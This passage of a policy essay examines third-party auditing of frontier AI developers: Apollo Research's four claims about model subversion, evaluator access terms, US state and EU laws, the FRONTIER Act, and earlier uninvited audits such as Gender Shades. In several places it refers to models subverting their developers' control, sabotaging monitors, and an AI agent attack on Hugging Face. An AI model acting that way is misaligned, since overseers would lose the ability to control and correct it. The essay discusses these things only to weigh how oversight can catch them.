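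A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. All four concern subversion, which here means that a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The developer must be able to say that:

- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
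- strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during use inside the company;
- the developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The evaluator would need different evidence to check each claim. For the first, the evaluator would review the training tasks and scoring for places where a model could score higher by getting around its overseers. For the second, the evaluator would run its own experiments, and for the third, it would examine records of how staff used the model. For the fourth, it could plant examples of subversive reasoning and see whether the developer's monitors caught them.

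Some of these claims are much harder to settle than others. A single transcript of a model sabotaging its monitor would falsify the claim that it never attempted subversion, but no number of transcripts without sabotage could fully verify it. That claim also depends on the one about detection, because if a model could plan an attack without leaving a readable trace, a clean record would mean very little. An honest evaluator can therefore often report only that it looked hard and found nothing, which is useful but doesn't verify the claim.

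A developer could also make the exercise easy by claiming very little. If it claims only that a model passed the company's internal tests, a rigorous auditor can confirm this without learning whether the model is safe. Apollo Research avoids the problem by naming the claims itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the criteria rather than only validate an approach the company has already picked. In the Frontier Model Forum's version of confirmation, the reviewer instead starts from work the developer has chosen to do. Setting the claims takes expertise, because it requires knowing what a safe company would need to be able to claim.

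OpenAI has agreed to try the method in a pilot announced on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company assessing the four claims. They will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, approves of OpenAI's choice of evaluators but not of the limits on their access.

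### The terms evaluators ask for

In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discussed the letter alongside Anthropic's choice of Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture would fail the letter's test unless someone judged that business insignificant. The rule makes sense because a consultancy with other business at stake could lose far more than the evaluation contract if it published an unwelcome finding. The rule would also keep large consultancies out of work that small evaluators want, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

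The evaluators also have rules about their own financial ties. METR takes no money from AI companies, although some of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, have given it access to their models free of charge, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Apollo Research takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

On 14 October 2026, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported the next day. In July, METR had outlined how outsiders should investigate incidents, including by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

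The interviews need to be private because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that managers ignored a warning while a manager is listening. That privacy may be hard to get. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that developers and evaluators were discussing measures such as having the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they worked. Another measure would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Both would protect trade secrets, but the second would lose one of the benefits Brundage and colleagues expect from auditors, which is that they can spot patterns across companies and pass on good practice.

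Prompt publication matters because developers replace their models every few months. A report on a model that nobody uses any more comes too late for most of the people who could have acted on it.

Openness about limits is the part of the proposal that METR can most easily carry out alone, and METR had already started. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that the participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Six days after the proposal, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was "relatively lightweight", that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing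 and that they had not changed any of their conclusions during its review of the draft. These disclosures help readers decide how far to rely on the review. They can't make up for weak access, but they do stop a developer from presenting a light review as a thorough one.

### Whether expertise is enough

Nobody elected METR or licensed Apollo Research. Their expertise gives people a reason to believe their findings, but it doesn't give them a right to inspect or oblige anyone to act on the results. Similarly, a food hygiene expert may know more than the council's inspector, but only the inspector can demand to see a restaurant's kitchen.

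Evaluators' expertise is also less settled than accountants'. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford and one of Brundage's co-authors, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations were getting less accurate as systems became more complex. Evaluators who acknowledge these limits are not overselling their work, and developers' own testers face the same difficulties. But evaluators can't yet say how far their results generalise, so their science alone gives them a weak claim to authority.

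The harshest criticism of the evaluators' standing has come from Gyges (2026), whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answered "No" four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Since October, METR has had the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, which answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

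Evaluators can reply that they claim less authority than the objection assumes. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements a company's internal safety work and outside regulation without replacing either. An auditor reports whether the evidence supports a claim, and other people decide what to do about it. This division of labor works well for narrow questions, such as whether a monitor caught a planted attack. It works less well for Apollo Research's four claims, which are meant to settle whether a company can safely continue developing frontier AI. How strong the evidence must be before work continues depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, and knowing how to test models does not qualify anyone to decide that for everyone else.

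Brundage and colleagues go further and propose checks on the evaluators themselves. They want an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and real penalties for bad work. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its legitimacy would come from the government, which would have final approval of its standards.

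Brundage and colleagues want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up the accreditation programme, so evaluators would at first be certifying one another, much as the developers plan to write their own standards under the White House Accord. The oversight body meets the objection better because an elected government would back it. But relying on it means conceding the critics' main point, since the evaluators' authority would come from the state. And a certificate would only show that an auditor was fit to examine a developer. The developer could still refuse access unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required the audit.

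## The case for giving auditors their authority by law

Anthropic can end METR's arrangement, and OpenAI need not invite Apollo Research back after its four months. People who want to give auditors legal authority therefore argue that auditors' standing requires laws that make developers admit them, set their qualifications, and penalize developers that obstruct them. Without required qualifications, a developer could hire someone unlikely to find anything, and the duty to admit auditors would be little more binding than a promise if there were no penalties.

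A law also addresses the complaint that nobody elected the evaluators. Legislators are accountable to voters, who bear the risk, and can delegate some of their authority to an auditor. In remarks quoted by the Daily Herald, Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's audit law in the state House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

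### What the laws require

In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted only one American AI law that requires a third-party audit, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to do so (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

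Illinois lawmakers modelled their frontier AI safety law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Neither of those two laws requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives their developers a way to show that they comply.

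| Law | Who must accept outside review | Who reviews | Access | What is published | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, yearly from 2028 | A qualified third party that the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
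| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Nobody | Anyone the developer chooses to use | No requirement | The developer's safety framework and the extent of any third-party testing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Anyone the developer chooses to use | No requirement | The developer's safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
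| California SB 813 | Nobody, since use is voluntary | Organizations that the state designates, under criteria due by January 2028 | No requirement | The state's criteria for designation | The organization can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | No requirement | The register | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
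| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office or experts it appoints; under the code, also outside evaluators the developer finds | The AI Office can demand access to the model, including source code | Under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

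### Illinois: a duty to be audited

The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must be competent and have access to people who know about frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

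The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which are mainly to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The report, signed by a lead auditor, must also explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, and list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest.

But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once a model can attack a power grid without human help. If the developer builds a model that needs a little help, it doesn't have to add those safeguards, and the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. The developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives the auditor authority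 to hold a company to its own rules, but not to judge whether those rules are good enough.

The law gives the auditor a broad right of access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. The developer may insist that the auditor read the unredacted versions on its premises and may restrict note-taking. However, the section on penalties doesn't list denying an auditor access as a violation. It does list failing to have an audit performed "as required", so the attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access doesn't count. No court has considered that argument yet. The maximum fine is $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers and a smaller share for the others.

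The developer also redacts the report before publishing it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, though it must describe and justify what it removed where it can do so safely. Even the attorney general has a right only to the redacted version. Only the attorney general can sue, so a user who thinks an audit was a sham can do no more than complain to that office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's law also expressly rules out private lawsuits.

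### California: rules for the auditors

Illinois requires audits but keeps no register of auditors. California will keep a register but requires no audits.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization" (IVO). Applicants must set out their qualifications and the methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but it must not depend on that company for its operations or accept a fee tied to the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO, for example for misleading statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

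No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" and says California acted because Washington was unable or unwilling to. A developer might still hire an IVO for protection in court, because an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An earlier version of the bill would have shielded certified developers from liability for harm. That would have made certification far more attractive to developers, but victims would have lost their claims even if the certification was lenient.

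AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the bill covers. An auditor may not seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on the audit if another relationship would impair its judgement. Members of the public can report misconduct. These rules are sensible, but they will have little effect on frontier AI until some law or customer makes developers buy audits.

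### Europe: a regulator that can demand access

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that expressly fines a developer for refusing access to its model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

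This power belongs to a public authority, the AI Office, and to the experts it appoints, so METR or Apollo Research can't invoke it without an appointment. The code of practice gives outside evaluators a more regular role because developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while the field is so small, but it means a developer can go without independent testing because there are too few evaluators.

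The Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, so it is much harder for European regulators to reach a model that a developer uses only internally in California. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise from such use. Illinois at least makes developers describe how they manage the risks of internal use.

### Independent verification organizations and regulatory markets

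California's IVOs come from a more ambitious idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". She first proposed it for AI with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning. Legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and any detailed rule they write will soon be out of date. Private organisations closer to the technology could write better technical standards and update them more quickly.

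In a regulatory market, the government sets only the outcome it wants, such as keeping the chance of a model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack below a certain level. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing how they would keep developers within that limit, and the government licenses those whose methods look good enough. Each developer must pay one of these private regulators for oversight, but can choose which. The private regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better tests. The government supervises them and revokes the licence of any whose clients exceed the limit.

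An IVO is a private verifier of this kind. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for the IVO model, turned the policy writer Dean Ball's version of it into draft legislation. States have borrowed different parts of the idea. Connecticut created a pilot in 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has ordered a study.

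LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so an IVO could win customers by being lenient. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. Fathom answers that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. That requires the government to know which verifiers are lenient, and it may have little evidence because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier leaves its client with a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careful one cuts the chance to 0.1%, the careless verifier's client still has about a 95% chance of avoiding disaster over five years, compared with 99.5% for the careful verifier's client. Both verifiers would probably have clean records, and the careless one would probably charge less.

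The government could look at smaller failures instead, such as safeguards that attackers have broken or incidents inside a company. It would then need its own experts to judge whether a minor incident was a sign of something worse. A regulatory market reduces the technical knowledge the state needs, but the state still has to know enough to supervise the private regulators.

### The FRONTIER Act

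The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the biggest developers to use IVOs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the bill's two levels of review. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously. The IVO would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company uses the model internally. It could therefore say that a company had set its threshold for a dangerous cyberattack too high, which an Illinois auditor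 has no duty to do.

According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs. BillTrack50 adds that the commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. IVOs would not get that power, but for the first time an unfavourable assessment could reach an American official able to stop the model.

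Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push a company to fix weaknesses early, instead of having to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is fair, because an IVO could report a serious but less urgent problem and the company could leave it unfixed.

The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a possible vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it passes before 2028,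 the Illinois audits may never start in their present form; otherwise, they will be the main test of compulsory auditing in the United States.

### Government institutes without legal powers

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over a model, even though both are government bodies.

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. An administration can therefore change the institute's purpose on its own, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when he renamed it in 2025. A draft law that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary standards. A White House order issued two days before the draft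 had also asked developers to give early access to their models voluntarily.

UK AISI has no statute of its own either, and its access to American models has depended on the American government as well as on the companies. The US administration blocked the institute's early access until October 2026. The institute's technical skill and agreements with developers did not prevent this. A British law would have given it a stronger claim on companies that sell AI in Britain, but that law would have been hard to enforce against an unreleased model on a server in California.

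Government institutes have other advantages over private evaluators. They don't need a developer's money, they can handle classified information about weapons, and they answer to elected ministers or officials.

### What developers think of these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. According to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, Anthropic representative Cesar Fernandez said the law formalised several things the leading companies already did voluntarily. This makes their support credible, but it also suggests that the law would not change much at those companies. It may have its greatest effect on developers that have done less voluntarily.

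Developers also helped shape the Illinois bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, legislators clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit covers and how company secrets are protected. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

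Developers have been less welcoming to other laws. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill whose requirements included yearly third-party audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Its lobbyists now back parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that Amuse on X cites. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier argument, though a federal law would also spare the company from stricter state laws. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

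### Cost, weak standards and political control

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised concerns about AB 1405 because audits are expensive and the auditing industry is still developing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

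For the largest developers, cost is a weak objection. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office. Staff time would add to that, but $400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue at which the Illinois law starts to apply. The scarcity of auditors is a more serious problem. Amuse on X warns that if only a handful of organisations hold licences, developers will queue for audits, and a new company could run out of money while it waits. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by reserving IVOs for very large developers and having Congress's auditors study the market each year. Starting audits in 2028 also gives the field time to grow, though it may not grow enough.

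Another worry is that a law will give official standing to weak tests. If evaluators can't yet say how far their results generalise, a certificate may reassure people more than it should. SB 813 responds by requiring the state to review its criteria regularly and announce that it doesn't endorse any AI system. The Illinois law avoids the hardest scientific questions by having auditors mainly check compliance. Both approaches reflect what auditors can do today, but they also mean that passing an audit will be fairly weak evidence that a model is safe.

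Missing records are another weak point, because an auditor who arrives in 2028 with full legal rights can't read logs that nobody kept. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Illinois law makes developers keep unredacted audit reports and the material they redact, but it doesn't generally require them to keep records of training or of how staff used a model.

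Political control is the hardest objection to answer. Whoever licenses the auditors can put pressure on them, and a government might use safety reviews to punish a company it dislikes or spare one it favours. It may also go easy on the industry because it needs the money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related investment in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

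Supporters of licensed private auditors say their model keeps politicians at a distance from individual judgements. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat who wants compulsory review by the government itself, thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. His plan would put someone with public authority in charge of the judgement, but it would also give the administration in office more direct control. Under either plan, published criteria, a right of appeal to the courts and several competing auditors would limit abuse but not eliminate it. The case for accepting this risk is that voters can replace a government that abuses its power over auditors, but not a developer that does the same.

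### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also use its existing powers after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safe its testing was.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct was a "public nuisance" because it put the public at risk, and that it broke the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The suit doesn't rely on any of California's laws about AI auditing. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking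 incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to test models, and that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents Bonta alleges, the penalties would total about $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI works would matter far more than the fine.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

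If the complaint against OpenAI is right, evaluators with no legal powers learned more about the attack, and sooner, than a state attorney general with a subpoena. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in, published their findings in August. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses OpenAI of obstructing him and answering with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

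A legal right of access may not always be better than an invitation. A company that wants a review can open its systems within days, while one that resists can make investigators fight for each document. But in a court case, a judge can order OpenAI to produce evidence and punish it for refusing, and OpenAI cannot end the case by withdrawing its consent.

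## The case for auditors whom developers did not invite

An invited evaluator needs the developer's consent, and an auditor with legal authority needs a legislature to act first. Some researchers think neither should be necessary. In their view, people affected by an AI system are entitled to answers about it, so anyone may test it and publish the results, and outsiders the company did not choose often hold it to account. Many of these researchers, including Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini, Abeba Birhane, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Rumman Chowdhury, studied facial recognition, hiring software or social media before ChatGPT existed. Shayne Longpre and others have applied the idea to general-purpose AI models. Researchers who hold this view often call such tests audits, although the testers usually have no more access than an ordinary customer.

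### How invited review can lend false credit

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared AI audits with audits in fields such as finance, food and medicine. They concluded that a third-party audit may be no better than one the company does itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and has to do little about the results. The company still gets credit for an independent check, because the public sees an outsider's name on the audit.

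The main examples come from hiring software. HireVue, which sells tools for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope and announced the results through its own public relations, and anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped frame the questions for its "cooperative audit". An employer might hear that an outsider had checked such a tool for bias and never learn whether it picks good employees.

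A company can borrow credibility from an outsider it hasn't hired. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be 100% accurate for all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview also faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its photographs of people's faces, which the accuracy claim did not address.

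Raji and colleagues also argue that a company's own staff and contractors tend to attend to the concerns of its customers and regulators. When a police force buys software, the people the police use it on are not the vendor's customers, so the vendor has little commercial reason to find out what worries them. Frontier AI could have a similar problem, because an evaluator that a developer invites to look for scheming has no particular reason to ask whether the chatbot gives bad mental health advice, one of the harms that Longpre and Appel say these systems already cause.

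This is a good argument against invited reviews like HireVue's, but not against all invited reviews. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, and it has told the company that one of its safety arguments was inadequate. Raji and colleagues also don't think uninvited testing is enough. They want an oversight board for auditors, legal access to companies' data, and a national system where the public could report harm from algorithms, which would direct auditors to the worst cases. They warn that complaints alone would be skewed, because residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about some problems.

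### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known uninvited audit began when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face-analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She described the experience to a House committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019).

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly men and lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well on them while failing on everyone else. They built their own collection from photographs of members of parliament. Women made up 44.6% of it and darker-skinned people 46.4%, with skin type graded on a scale that dermatologists use. They needed no special permission to run the tests, because they sent the photographs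 through the interfaces that the three companies sold to software developers.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that no product it tested misclassified the gender of more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but that the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that the products also did worse on women than on men and on darker skin than on lighter skin, but that the disparities were larger when the researchers looked at gender and skin type together.

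Buolamwini and Gebru followed the computer security practice of warning a company about a flaw before telling the public. They sent their paper, with the company names removed, to the three companies on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018.

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

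| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions of their products, IBM within 66 days. Each product became both fairer and more accurate overall, with the largest gains for darker-skinned women.

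It is harder to say how much of this the audit caused. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their results can't show what would have happened to a company without an audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates. Ruchir Puri, IBM's chief scientist for research, said he answered an email from Buolamwini "pretty much right away", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The auditors had not given the photographs to any company between the two tests, which makes it less likely that the companies had simply tuned their products to those photographs.

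To make its systems fairer, IBM built a database of a million faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to their use in facial recognition. Buolamwini also wanted more than lower error rates, because accurate software can help the police watch people. In 2019 she asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until it had written rules for the technology. Even a company that fixed every problem the audit had measured could still be selling a product she thought the police should not have.

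### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon sold its face software, Rekognition, to the police. The day after the press reported the second audit, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the audit misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main objection was that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as gender, whereas the police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He also said that the auditors had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold, which is how sure the software must be before a result counts. Amazon told police to use 99%. In its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, Amazon had found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how well the software recognised gender.

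ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology policy think tank, agreed that newspapers had confused the two technologies, which was a fair complaint about the headlines. Buolamwini replied that any software that analyses faces needs checking for bias, that some customers keep using old versions, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. She also said Amazon had not published the demographic make-up of its test photographs. About two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, took her side in an open letter. They argued that many experts see the two technologies as closely related, and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

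Wood's point about thresholds was stronger than the auditors' supporters tended to admit. When IBM ran its own version of the test, it counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found about 17%. But which figure matters depends on how customers use the product. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, an Amazon customer, said it did not set or use a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

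Amazon also asked people to trust a test they could not inspect over one whose method anyone could read and criticise. It said it would welcome standard tests from NIST, but Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition before Gender Shades. When it did in 2019, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the software. This supported the auditors' view that bias was a problem in facial recognition too, but did not show how biased Rekognition was.

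In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* says the pause was meant to give Congress time to write rules, and concedes nothing to the auditors. The company extended the ban in 2021 but would not say why, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). The auditors got much of what they wanted, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced Amazon at least as much as the error rates did.

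IBM accepted the judgement of Buolamwini and her colleagues and Amazon rejected it, although the auditors had the same credentials and the same lack of legal power in both cases. Amazon could reject the finding without providing a reproducible test, and the auditors had to rely on other researchers, civil rights groups and legislators to keep pressure on the company.

### Terms of service and safe harbor

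Chatbot testers may have to break a developer's terms of service to do their work, a problem that Buolamwini and Gebru largely avoided. For example, a tester has to ask a model to help write malicious software to find out whether it will, and the terms may forbid that request. In 2024 Longpre and seven other researchers announced an open letter on this problem through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found that terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often ruled out research into models' weaknesses. The companies could sue researchers or suspend their accounts, and researchers who lost accounts might also lose other work that depended on them. Criminals care much less about breaking the terms, so the terms mainly discourage honest people from looking for flaws that criminals exploit.

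The legal risk came mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technical locks. Longpre and his co-authors pointed out that OpenAI had already asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by The New York Times, alleging that the newspaper's research on its model was hacking.

The letter's signatories asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or restrict their accounts for that testing. Researchers who broke the law or published carelessly would get no protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher attacking a model looks much like a criminal attacking it. The authors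 suggested that independent third parties could help tell the two apart, in advance or when a researcher appealed a suspension.

Some developers already had a safe harbor for conventional security research, such as breaking into other people's accounts. But Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings might embarrass the company. Cohere allowed attacks on its models for testing but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though its scope remained somewhat unclear.

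That was the situation in 2024, and it is unclear how many developers have followed OpenAI since. The pledges of September 2026 and the White House Accord cover only evaluators the companies have accepted.

### Coordinated flaw reporting

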